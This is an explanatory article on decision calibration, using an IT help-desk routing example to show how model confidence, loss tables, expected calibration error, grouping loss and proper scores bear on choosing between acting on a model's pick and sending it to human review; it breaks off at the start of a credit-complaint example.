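# Decision Calibration and the Usefulness of Model Confidence for Downstream Choices

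## From a confidence number to an action

A model's confidence is calibrated when the probability it attaches to its answers matches the rate at which those answers turn out to be right. The idea is an old one in forecasting, where it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain (Gopalan and Hu, 2025, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*). It became a standard concern in machine learning after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the neural networks of their day were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but attached confidences well above their accuracy. Much research since then has tried to measure and reduce this mismatch. A smaller literature studies how useful calibration is to whoever has to act on a model's confidence.

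Suppose a company's IT help desk uses a model to pick a queue for each incoming ticket (hardware, access, HR and so on) and attach a confidence to the pick. The model assigns one ticket to "access" with 85% confidence. A person or a program must then either send the ticket to that queue or pass it to a human reviewer. Whether 85% is high enough to send it depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which the confidence doesn't measure.

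### The cost of a mistake

A loss function is a table that gives a number for how bad each action is under each outcome. Suppose a help desk assigns a loss of 10 to a ticket in the wrong queue, because it sits there until somebody notices and sends it back. A review has a loss of 1, and correct routing has a loss of 0.

| | The pick is right | The pick is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the pick | 0 | 10 |
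| Send to review | 1 | 1 |

If we take the confidence p at face value, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × 10, and review has a loss of 1 whatever happens. The best response is the action with the lower expected loss, so acting is best when (1 − p) × 10 < 1, or p > 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. This 0.9 is the action threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected loss than the alternative. At 85%, acting has an expected loss of 1.5, so the ticket goes to review. If an error has loss L and review has loss c, the threshold is 1 − c/L, which depends only on the ratio of the two losses.

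The threshold is sensitive to that ratio. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, studied nearly the same case on a public collection of 47,837 tickets in eight categories, with a cost of 5 for a wrong route and 1 for human triage. The threshold is then 0.80, and the 85% ticket goes straight to its queue. Gupta chose those costs for illustration and leaves each organisation to estimate its own. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, did make such an estimate for content moderation, from reviewers' hourly pay and the customers a firm loses through missed errors. Review came out at about 0.64 of the cost of an error. Under the simple rule that puts the threshold at 0.36, so it would pay to accept an answer that is more likely wrong than right. (They set their own cutoff by a search on held-out data, which landed near 0.5.)

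Reviewers also make mistakes, and Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, includes them in the rule. If a share r of reviewed cases is still wrong after review, review has an expected cost of c + rL and is better than acting directly only when confidence is below 1 − r − c/L. If help desk reviewers leave 5% of tickets in the wrong queue, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85, and both actions have an expected cost of 1.5 for our ticket. If they leave 10% wrong, the threshold falls to 0.80, and the ticket should go through without review. If r + c/L is 1 or more, review is never worthwhile.

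Any choice between two actions has a threshold of this kind. Gopalan and Hu give the example of carrying an umbrella. If carrying one on a dry day means a loss of 0.1 and getting wet means a loss of 0.9, the best policy is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the general formula, due to Elkan, as the loss from a false positive divided by the sum of the losses from a false positive and a false negative. The formula also works for the help desk if we count only avoidable losses. Acting on a wrong pick wastes 10 − 1 = 9 and reviewing a right one wastes 1, so the threshold is again 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

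### Confidence calibration and its average error

All of this arithmetic assumes that p is the real rate, which was not true of one of Gupta's classifiers, a logistic regression on word frequencies. With costs of 5 and 1, it should route tickets at a confidence of 0.80 or more. But when Gupta tried five cutoffs on a separate calibration set, 0.60 had the lowest cost. On the test tickets, the cost per ticket was 0.472 with a cutoff of 0.60, 0.556 with a cutoff of 0.80, and 0.763 when every ticket was routed. The coverage and accuracy that Gupta gives for each cutoff imply that the classifier chose the right queue for about 85% of tickets with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7. It was underconfident, so the 0.80 cutoff sent many correct picks to review.

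A model has confidence calibration when, among the cases where it gives its top answer probability p, that answer is right a fraction p of the time. For example, Guo and colleagues expect a calibrated model to get 80 predictions right out of 100 made with confidence 0.8. Distribution calibration is stricter because it covers the probabilities of all the classes, not just the top one.

Nobody can check the condition exactly, because few tickets share a confidence of 0.85. The usual workaround is to group cases into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE). Here is the ECE for 100 invented help-desk tickets.

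| Bin | Tickets | Average confidence | Right picks | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 46 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.85 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Low | 20 | 0.60 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| **ECE** | | | | | | **0.080** |

On average, confidence and accuracy differ by 8 percentage points. Our ticket with 85% confidence falls in the middle bin, where only 70% of picks are right, so the expected loss from routing it is 3 rather than 1.5.

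ECE depends on how we choose the bins. If we merge the middle and low bins, the overconfidence in one partly cancels the underconfidence in the other. The merged bin has 50 tickets with an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.70, and ECE drops to 0.04 even though the model hasn't changed. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives this as one reason to distrust ECE as an estimate. Chance also affects ECE. If a model is perfectly calibrated at 85%, it can easily get 23 or 28 of 30 tickets right, and either count shows up as a gap. Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *TypedBench*, correct for this by simulation. They keep a model's confidences, draw right and wrong outcomes at random at those rates, and compute the ECE of this simulated, perfectly calibrated model. They report the real ECE as a multiple of the simulated one, and a multiple of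 up to about 1.5 can be due to chance.

### Accuracy and ranking are different things

A calibrated model can be useless. The picks in the table are right 81% of the time. A model that made the same picks with a confidence of 0.81 each time would have an ECE of zero, but the help desk, with its threshold of 0.9, would send every ticket to review. Simeone makes this point with a forecaster who always gives the long-run average, as do Gopalan and Hu.

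ECE also changes with accuracy when the confidence carries no information. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. Its ECE is the distance between q and its accuracy. If two models give every answer a confidence of 1.0, the one with 60% accuracy has an ECE of 0.40 and the one with 90% accuracy has an ECE of 0.10, although neither model's confidence helps identify its errors. When they compared pairs of language models, a larger accuracy advantage tended to come with a larger apparent calibration advantage (the correlation between the accuracy gap and the ECE gap was −0.67, since lower ECE is better). Once they controlled for accuracy, the model that had looked better calibrated often no longer did.

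The help desk also needs confidence scores that separate right picks from wrong ones. The common measure of this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

In an extreme case from Gupta's tickets, GPT-4o-mini, an older and small OpenAI model, returned a confidence of 1.000 on all 1,000 tickets and was right on 45.9% of them. Gupta then recalibrated it with isotonic regression, which uses labelled cases to map each confidence to a new value without reversing their order. Every 1.000 became 0.480. ECE fell from 0.541 to 0.021, but AUROC stayed at 0.500 because all the tickets still had the same confidence. Gupta tested four models with two prompt variants each, and after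 recalibration seven of the eight set-ups had no ticket above the 0.80 threshold. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with worked examples, had 19, all of them correct. The models had seen only the queue names and at most three examples per queue, without definitions, which partly explains their low accuracy. The failure to rank is more worrying, and newer models have not clearly overcome it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of agent tasks. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Ranking generally improved on simulated customer service but not on the general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

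### Where a language model's confidence comes from

An ordinary classifier computes a probability for each class before giving its answer. A language model writes text, and several different numbers can serve as its confidence in that text.

Token probabilities are the most direct source of a confidence number. A model assigns a probability to each token (piece of text) it generates, and for a short answer these can be averaged. The result depends heavily on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept answers from five open models fixed and changed only the text before each answer when measuring its probability. The average score rose from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. AUROC also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757, so the ranking of the answers by confidence changed.

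One can also ask the model for a number, usually between 0 and 100. This works with any model, including those whose token probabilities the vendor keeps private, but the numbers cluster near the top of the range. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is right.

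A third source is agreement between samples. The user asks the model the same question repeatedly, for example 20 times in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), and uses the share of samples that match the answer as the confidence number. This multiplies the compute needed, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that a model can be consistently wrong.

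The last source is a trained readout: a small second model that learns from labelled examples to predict whether the big model's answer is right. Its input may be the big model's internal activations. On questions where small models' stated confidence was almost worthless, such probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. Bachar and colleagues needed no access to the internals. They fed a simple regression with token probabilities, the stated confidence, and flags for answers in which the model marked the evidence or the moderation policy as inconclusive. The price is a set of labelled answers from the actual task. (Decision models, a recent kind of model that returns probabilities over answers the caller supplies and generates no text, build the number into their output.)

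The four sources can give different confidences for the same answer, so a claim that the model is calibrated applies only to one way of getting the number, on one population of cases.

### Who uses the number

Some users of a model's confidence are programs with a fixed threshold. The help desk's routing script compares each ticket's confidence with 0.9 and acts on the result, and no person looks at the tickets it lets through. An error in the confidence changes what the script does only when it moves the confidence to the other side of 0.9.

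An organisation's reviewers may be able to read only so many cases a day. Lonkar treats this as minimising total cost under a cap on the share of documents sent to review. If the threshold from the cost table would send more documents to review than the cap allows, the organisation has to use its reviewers' time on the cases most likely to be wrong. Ranking the cases by confidence then matters more than the exact confidence values.

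A person who reads "85%" on a screen decides whether to act, verify or defer, usually without a written loss table. They may have information about the ticket that the model lacks, and they may act as if the probability were higher or lower than 85%.

Vendors and researchers mostly offer these users one figure, a low ECE, and the help desk's table gives some reason to doubt its usefulness. With an ECE of 0.08, the script makes the cheaper choice in every bin. It acts on the high bin, where 92% of picks are right, and sends the other two to review. Now suppose an update makes the middle and low bins perfectly calibrated but lowers accuracy in the high bin from 92% to 88%. ECE falls to 0.035, but the script still acts on the same 50 tickets. Six of those picks are now wrong, and the errors cost 60, while reviewing all 50 tickets would have cost 50. When, if ever, does a low ECE help the program,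 the organisation or the person?

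## What calibration guarantees to someone who acts on it

In the simplest case, a model's ECE, computed without bins, is exactly zero. Anyone who acts on its forecasts then has two guarantees, whatever their loss table. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call them "no surprises" and "no regrets". No surprises means that the average loss the user computes in advance from the forecasts equals the average loss they incur. No regrets means that no other way of turning the forecasts into actions has a lower average loss than the best response.

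### The proof for a yes/no outcome

Let y be 1 if the model's pick is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let ℓ(a, y) be the loss from action a under outcome y. Calibration means that among the cases with forecast p, a fraction p have y = 1. If we take the forecast at face value, action a has the expected loss

L(a, p) = p × ℓ(a, 1) + (1 − p) × ℓ(a, 0),

and the best response is the action that makes L(a, p) smallest. Now take any other rule that assigns an action to each forecast value.

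1. Look only at the cases with one particular forecast p. The rule depends on nothing but the forecast, so it takes the same action a in all of them. If a fraction q of these cases have y = 1, their average loss is L(a, q).
2. Calibration means that q = p, so the average loss is L(a, p). The user could have computed this number before seeing any outcome.
3. No action has a smaller L(a, p) than the best response, so in this group of cases the rule can't do better than the best response.
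4. The same holds for every other forecast value, and therefore for the average over all cases.

The second step proves that there are no surprises for any decision rule, not only the best response. The third and fourth steps prove that there are no regrets. Simeone follows the same steps for outcomes with more than two values, which require the model to have distribution calibration.

We can check this on the 100 help-desk tickets from the ECE table. The model's picks were right for 46 of the 50 tickets in the high bin and for 35 of the other 50. Suppose a recalibrated model forecasts 0.92 for the first group and 0.70 for the second, which makes it perfectly calibrated on these tickets. An error still has a loss of 10, and a review has a loss of 1. With two forecast values and two actions, there are only four possible rules.

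| Rule | Loss computed from the forecasts | Loss incurred |
|---|---|---|
| Act at 0.92, review at 0.70 (best response) | 40 + 50 = 90 | 4 errors and 50 reviews = 90 |
| Review everything | 50 + 50 = 100 | 100 reviews = 100 |
| Act on everything | 40 + 150 = 190 | 19 errors = 190 |
| Review at 0.92, act at 0.70 | 50 + 150 = 200 | 50 reviews and 15 errors = 200 |

A miscalibrated model can meet one guarantee and fail the other. Suppose each ticket's forecast were its bin's average confidence in the original model. The script would again follow the rule with the lowest loss, 90, and have no regret. But a manager who budgets from the forecasts would expect a loss of 25 + 50 = 75, which is 15 too low.

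That model's loss table happened to suit it. In its middle bin the forecast is 0.85 but only 70% of picks are right, so any action threshold between 0.70 and 0.85 leads to the wrong action. For example, a review loss of 2 would put the threshold at 0.80. The script would then act on these tickets at an average loss of 3, when reviewing them would have a loss of only 2. Such a threshold exists wherever the forecast differs from the true rate, so only perfect calibration rules out regret for every loss table. Gopalan and colleagues credit this equivalence to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra.

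### Swap regret

The "regret" in the second guarantee is swap regret, the loss a decision-maker could have avoided over a run of cases by replacing each action with the one that would have been best, judged after the outcomes are known. A replacement must apply to every case where the original action was taken. "Review every ticket that I acted on" is allowed, but "review the tickets that turned out wrong" isn't, because nobody could have followed that policy at the time.

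Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, use a stronger version of swap regret, in which the decision-maker may choose a replacement for each forecast value and not just for each action. Suppose a help desk loses 10 for each wrong answer it acts on and 1 for each ticket it reviews. It acts on 100 tickets with a forecast of 0.95, of which 99 are right, and on 100 tickets with a forecast of 0.91, of which 85 are right, so its loss is 10 + 150 = 160. Reviewing all 200 tickets would raise the loss to 200, so the help desk has no swap regret in the ordinary sense. Reviewing only the tickets with a forecast of 0.91 would lower the loss to 10 + 100 = 110, so its swap regret in the stronger sense is 50.

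In symbols, the stronger swap regret is

average of ℓ(best response to p, y) − smallest average of ℓ(κ(p), y) over all rules κ,

where κ(p) is the action that the rule κ assigns to the forecast p. "No regrets" is the statement that this difference is zero. Ordinary swap regret is then zero too, since replacing one action with another throughout is also a rule that depends only on the forecast.

Foster and Hart also work out the regret of a miscalibrated forecaster exactly. Cases with forecast p and true rate q contribute the loss from the best response to p minus the loss from the best response to q, with both losses computed at the true rate. For tickets forecast at 0.91, this is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 per ticket, which gives the 50 above. For tickets forecast at 0.95, it is zero, because the true rate of 0.99 calls for the same action. The size of the gap matters to this user only when the gap changes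 the action.

### Where the guarantee comes from

Early work on calibration was about the forecaster. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid used weather forecasting as his example and cited evidence that experienced forecasters are mostly well calibrated. He proved that forecasters whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learn each day's outcome before the next forecast, must be certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run, however bad their record so far. Dawid thought this was a serious problem for the Bayesian theory of rational belief. He explicitly set aside the question of how other people should use the forecasts.

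*Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) studies two players who repeatedly play the same game. Before each round, each player forecasts the other's move and then plays the best response to that forecast. Foster and Vohra proved that if both players' forecasts are calibrated, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the players move as if an umpire had privately recommended a move to each of them, and neither can gain by always replacing one recommended move with another while the other player obeys. This means that neither player has any swap regret.

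Their argument groups the rounds by action, whereas the proof above grouped cases by forecast. In every round where a player chose move x, x was the best response to the forecast. Expected payoffs are linear in the probabilities, so x is also the best response to the average of those forecasts. Calibration makes that average match how often the opponent actually played each move in those rounds, so x was the best response to those frequencies too. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) credits this 1997 paper with the general result that agents who best respond to calibrated predictions have vanishing swap regret.

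The guarantee is useful only if forecasters can achieve calibration, and *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that they can. If the forecaster chooses each forecast partly at random, and the weather can't depend on the result of the draw, the forecaster can be calibrated in the long run against any sequence of rainy and dry days. This requires no assumption about how the weather works. Without randomness, calibration can be impossible. For example, if it rains exactly on the days when the forecast chance of rain is under 50%, every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

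### What the proof takes for granted

The forecast must cover every outcome that affects the loss. Suppose misrouting a ticket has a loss of 10 if it is a routine request and 200 if it is a security incident. A forecast that the pick is right with probability 0.92 does not give the split of the remaining 0.08 between these two cases, so neither guarantee applies to this loss table.

The guarantee also requires exact calibration. If the forecast is 0.95 and the true rate is 0.92, a user who acts underestimates the loss by 0.03 × 10 = 0.3 per ticket, and may have regret if the threshold lies between the two numbers. For losses in a bounded range, Gopalan and colleagues show that regret is at most a fixed multiple of ECE, so a small calibration error limits the regret.

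The no-regret guarantee covers only people who choose the best response to the forecasts. A cautious manager who reviews everything under 0.95 can still compute the loss of that policy correctly from calibrated forecasts, but may incur a larger loss than necessary. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a large online retailer whose staff had learned to buy more than an old, uncalibrated model suggested. The company replaced the model with a neural network that was calibrated and much more accurate, and lost money until the staff changed this habit.

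The rules in the proof use only the forecast. If the user has other information, a better rule may exist, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. Suppose that 20 of the 50 tickets with a forecast of 0.70 are password resets, and that the model always routes these correctly. Acting on the resets and reviewing the other 30 reduces the total loss from 90 to 70. The forecasts alone would have put the loss from acting on those 20 tickets at 60, but it is zero, so there is surprise as well as regret. *Proper Calibeating* makes the general point that regret can only stay the same or rise when the comparison includes rules with more information.

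For either guarantee to hold, the user's cases must also come from the population on which calibration was checked. Gopalan and Hu describe a model of disease risk that is calibrated over all patients but not over the few with a particular medical history. A doctor who sees only those patients has neither guarantee. Training on several populations at once doesn't necessarily solve this. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) shows that a model with the lowest possible worst-case loss across a set of populations can still have different calibration errors in each.

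Finally, the guarantee covers the average loss over cases, so it doesn't limit the loss from any single ticket or how bad an unlucky week can be. Simeone considers an agent who wants the best result they can count on with, say, 95% probability. Such an agent needs a set of outcomes that contains the true one with that probability, and the action whose worst result within the set is best. The user also can't treat each ticket separately when reviewers' time is limited, because sending one ticket to review may leave no room for another.

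### Trust in a forecast and its value

When these conditions hold, the user can treat the forecasts as probabilities without studying the model's record. In their 2021 paper, Foster and Hart imagine a traveller who lands in an unfamiliar city and hears the chance of rain. Locals may have learned from experience which forecasts call for an umbrella. The traveller has not, but if every city's forecasts are calibrated, the same personal threshold works everywhere, whether it is 20% for a timid traveller or 99% for a hardy one. Calibration also lets one team in a company improve the forecasts while another keeps track of costs and constraints, without either needing to understand the other's work.

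A forecast can be trustworthy in this sense and still contain very little information. In Foster and Hart's method for achieving calibration, for example, the forecaster chooses each new forecast so that its error will tend to offset past errors, which requires no insight into tomorrow's weather. Foster and Hart suggest calling this "backcasting" rather than forecasting.

Calibration also does not single out one correct probability for each case. Gopalan and Hu point out that two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%. Each figure matches how often it rains on the days when that forecaster gives it, but the two sets of days differ. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, likewise makes the correct probability depend on how much information the forecaster uses.

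Both guarantees compare ways of acting on the same forecasts, so they can't show whether another model's forecasts would be better. If a model forecasts 0.81 for every ticket, its user has no surprises and no regrets, but the user's loss is 1 per ticket, compared with 0.90 under the equally calibrated forecasts of 0.92 and 0.70.

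## Perfectly calibrated forecasts that serve decisions badly

Suppose a model is right on 80% of a help desk's tickets and gives every pick a confidence of 0.8, so it is perfectly calibrated. If an error has a loss of 10 and a review has a loss of 1, acting on a pick has an expected loss of 2, so the help desk reviews every ticket at a loss of 1 each. A second model makes the same picks but gives half of them a confidence of 1.0 and the other half 0.6, and it is also perfectly calibrated. The help desk acts on the first half without error and reviews the rest, for an average loss of 0.5 per ticket. Both models have an accuracy of 80% and an ECE of zero, but the first leads to twice the loss of the second.

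A model that is well calibrated but less useful for decisions is easy to build. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, measured a popular image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as its confidence in every later answer. On 40,000 test images, this cut ECE from 9.42 to 0.18 percentage points. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method that divides the model's raw scores by a fitted constant, reduced it only to 2.59. Accuracy was 85.14% with both methods, since neither changes the answers. Chidambaram and Ge list several widely cited papers that report only accuracy and ECE or close variants of it, and by those two measures the constant confidence is the better method.

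The constant confidence does worse on other measures. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, was 0.275, compared with 0.220 for temperature scaling. Its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the true outcome, was 1.45, compared with 0.57, although most of that difference arises because the trick spreads the leftover probability evenly over the classes the model didn't choose.

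### Two calibrated models that swap places

Model A is the model with forecasts of 1.0 and 0.6. It is at least as good as the constant model whatever the losses from errors and reviews. Model B makes the same picks and is also perfectly calibrated, but it gives 80% of them a confidence of 0.9 and the other 20% a confidence of 0.4. Its accuracy is again 80% (0.72 + 0.08). For simplicity, an error has a loss of 1, and the loss of a review varies.

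| Review loss | Threshold | Model A, loss per ticket | Model B, loss per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | Reviews the 0.6 half: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | Reviews everything: 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Acts on everything: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | Acts at 0.9, reviews at 0.4: 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18 |

When the review loss is low, the help desk would review almost any ticket, and A is better because it identifies a large group that needs no review. When the review loss is high, only the picks most likely to be wrong are worth reviewing. B is then better because it puts those in a small group where most picks are wrong, whereas A's doubtful half is still right 60% of the time. The two models do equally well at a review loss of about 0.27.

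In the early 1950s David Blackwell asked when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision problem. The resulting order is only partial, so for some pairs neither source is at least as good on every problem. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, give a test for calibrated forecasts of a yes/no outcome that we can apply to A and B by hand. The test averages, over all tickets, the amount by which each forecast falls short of a threshold t, counting zero if it doesn't. At the help desk, acting on a ticket with forecast p has an expected loss of 1 − p and a review has a loss of 1 − t, so reviewing a ticket with p below t reduces the expected loss by t − p. The average shortfall is therefore the average reduction in loss that reviews make possible. A model is at least as informative as another, in Blackwell's sense, if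 its average shortfall is at least as large at every threshold.

At a threshold of 0.9, the average shortfall is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for A and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for B. At 0.6, it is zero for A and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for B. Each model has the smaller shortfall at one of these thresholds, so neither is more informative than the other. Both are at least as informative as a constant forecast of 0.8, whose shortfall is zero up to a threshold of 0.8 and never exceeds theirs above it.

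When neither of two calibrated predictors dominates the other, *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* uses a numerical measure to compare them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which compares people's judgments in medical classification, instead accepts that there is no ranking independent of context, because the value of a judgment depends on the threshold for intervening. Either way, a vendor who knows nothing of its customers' costs can't tell them whether A or B is better for them, even though both are calibrated.

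### A small error just above the threshold

Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so users see a small ECE. Suppose a model is calibrated on 95% of tickets, and on the other 5% it reports 0.92 confidence but is right only 72% of the time. Its ECE is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, which most buyers would find excellent.

With the original losses of 10 and 1, the threshold is 0.9 and the script acts on the bad tickets. Acting on one has an expected loss of 2.8, while reviewing it has a loss of 1. A batch of 10,000 tickets contains 500 bad ones. Acting on them produces 140 errors and a loss of 1,400, compared with 500 for reviewing them all, so the script wastes 900, or 0.09 per ticket in the batch. This is close to the worst case, because with these losses and an ECE of 0.01 the script can't waste more than 0.1 per ticket. If the model had instead been overconfident by 0.01 on every ticket, its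 ECE would have been the same, but the script would have chosen wrongly only for forecasts between 0.90 and 0.91, and wasted at most 0.1 on each.

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for a choice between two actions. When miscalibration changes the action, it increases the expected loss by the distance from the true rate to the threshold, multiplied by the sum of the two avoidable losses. For the bad tickets this is 10 × (0.90 − 0.72) = 1.8.

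The formula was tested on hate-speech detection, with six pretrained models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. Its estimates agreed closely with how much each model's decisions improved after isotonic regression (r² = 0.88). ECE and three other measures of calibration error correlated very little with the improvement, for any of five recalibration methods. This is strong evidence against using ECE to decide whether a model needs recalibrating, though it comes from one kind of task with a yes/no outcome.

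### Cases that share a score

Recalibration would solve the problem of the bad tickets by lowering every 0.92 to 0.72. Now suppose the model also gives 0.92 to another 20% of tickets and is right on 97% of those. Bad tickets are then a fifth of all tickets at 0.92, so accuracy on the whole group is 0.2 × 0.72 + 0.8 × 0.97 = 0.92, and the model is perfectly calibrated. But the script still acts on the same 500 bad tickets and wastes 900. Recalibration can't help, because it would give all the tickets at 0.92 the same new value.

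Grouping loss is the loss from giving one score to cases whose true probabilities differ. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates it with a calibrated classifier that gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6. Exactly 60% of them have cancer, but the rate might be 100% in one subgroup and 20% in another. Under squared error, the grouping loss at a given score is the variance of the true probabilities among the cases that receive it. For the tickets at 0.92, it is 0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.01.

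The same grouping loss can be harmful or harmless, depending on the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) work out the smallest and largest waste that a given variance can cause. For a score of 0.92, a variance of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.9, the waste must be between 0.08 and 0.41 per ticket. The actual waste is 0.36, since a fifth of the tickets waste 1.8 each. If a review had a loss of 5, the threshold would be 0.5, and the help desk would want to act on both the good and the bad tickets, so nothing would be wasted. Grouping loss does the most harm when the score is close to the threshold.

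### The three parts of a proper score

A proper score is a penalty on forecasts that is lowest on average for a forecaster who gives the true probability. The Brier score and log loss are both proper. Let S be the forecast, C the rate at which the outcome occurs among cases with that forecast, Q the true probability given everything the model could know about the case, and Y the outcome (1 or 0). The Brier score then splits into three parts:

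average (S − Y)² = average (S − C)² + average (C − Q)² + average Q(1 − Q).

The first part is calibration error, the second is grouping loss, and the third is irreducible uncertainty, which remains even if the forecast equals Q. Similar splits exist for other proper scores. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) credits DeGroot and Fienberg with an earlier two-part version for yes/no outcomes, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues take the three-part version from Kull and Flach (2015).

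The table shows the split for the good and bad tickets, which together make up a quarter of the batch, under three sets of forecasts. The last column gives the loss wasted per ticket with the 0.9 threshold.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Grouping loss | Irreducible | Brier score | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad 0.92, good 0.97 | 0.0080 | 0 | 0.0636 | 0.0716 | 0.36 |
| Bad 0.92, good 0.92 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0636 | 0.0736 | 0.36 |
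| Bad 0.72, good 0.97 | 0 | 0 | 0.0636 | 0.0636 | 0 |

The forecasts in the second row are perfectly calibrated, but they have a worse Brier score than the miscalibrated forecasts in the first row and waste just as much. Recalibration turns the first row into the third but doesn't change the second.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, draw the same conclusion for proper scores in general. Recalibration can reduce only the calibration error, and reducing the grouping loss takes a score that retains more of the model's information about the case. In their example, half the cases have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1. A calibrated model that predicts 0.5 for every case has a Brier score of 0.25, of which 0.16 is grouping loss. The "irreducible" loss is irreducible only relative to the available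 information, so better data about each case can reduce it too.

The split doesn't show whether the help desk should choose A or B. Both have a Brier score of 0.12, and because they make the same picks on the same tickets, they have the same irreducible uncertainty and therefore the same grouping loss. To choose between them, the help desk needs to know its review loss, or at least a range for it.

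### Estimating what a score hides

Grouping loss can't be computed directly because nobody observes the true probability for a single ticket. The 2022 paper instead takes cases with about the same score, divides them into regions by their features, and compares how often the model is right in each region. If the score is 0.7 and the model is right 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another, the true probabilities behind that score vary at least that much. The estimate is a lower bound because probabilities may also vary within a region. The paper found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, especially when the data differed from the training data.

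Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, developed an estimator that needs fewer cases. They first recalibrate the model, then fit a decision tree to the difference between each outcome and its recalibrated score. The tree sorts cases by their features into leaves where the model tends to be overconfident or underconfident by a similar amount. On the help-desk tickets, an ideal tree would find one leaf with an average difference of −0.20, holding a fifth of the tickets at 0.92, and another with +0.05, holding the rest. Squaring these averages and weighting them by each leaf's share of the tickets gives 0.01, the correct grouping loss. In practice the squares come out too large, since even a perfectly calibrated leaf has a nonzero average by chance, so the estimator subtracts the expected size of this effect.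 They also use separate cases to build the tree and to compute the averages in its leaves, so that noise the tree has fitted doesn't count as a pattern.

For decisions, the useful output is an estimate for each case. A bad ticket has a score of 0.92, which its leaf corrects to 0.72. This is below the threshold of 0.9, so the ticket should go to review, and the estimated loss from trusting the original score is 10 × (0.9 − 0.72) = 1.8. A good ticket's leaf corrects the same score to 0.97, which doesn't change the action. A threshold on the original score can't separate the two tickets, because both have 0.92.

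Melo and colleagues applied this to language models answering questions with uncertain outcomes. Grouping loss was substantial, though smaller in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. They then built a cascade, in which a cheap model passes a case to a stronger one when the estimated loss from trusting the cheap model is high. The cascade was more accurate and cost less than competing methods. The method needs enough labelled cases from the task itself to fill the leaves.

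The earlier hate-speech experiments support this. None of the more elaborate recalibration methods improved decisions more than plain isotonic regression did. Methods that use the text itself, such as fine-tuning the model's last layer or training a second model on the first model's internal representation and forecast, improved decisions more. An estimate of how much grouping loss worsened decisions explained about half the variation in these additional gains, while calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC each explained a tenth or less.

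### A check that passes a constant forecast

In *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) show how badly a calibration check can mislead someone choosing a model. Their models predict whether a credit card complaint will end with the company paying the customer. The company escalates a complaint if the forecast is above 0.2. It loses 0.2 for each unnecessary escalation and 0.8 for each complaint that it fails to escalate and that ends in payment. They tested each model on the same 10,000 complaints, of which 16.9% ended in payment.

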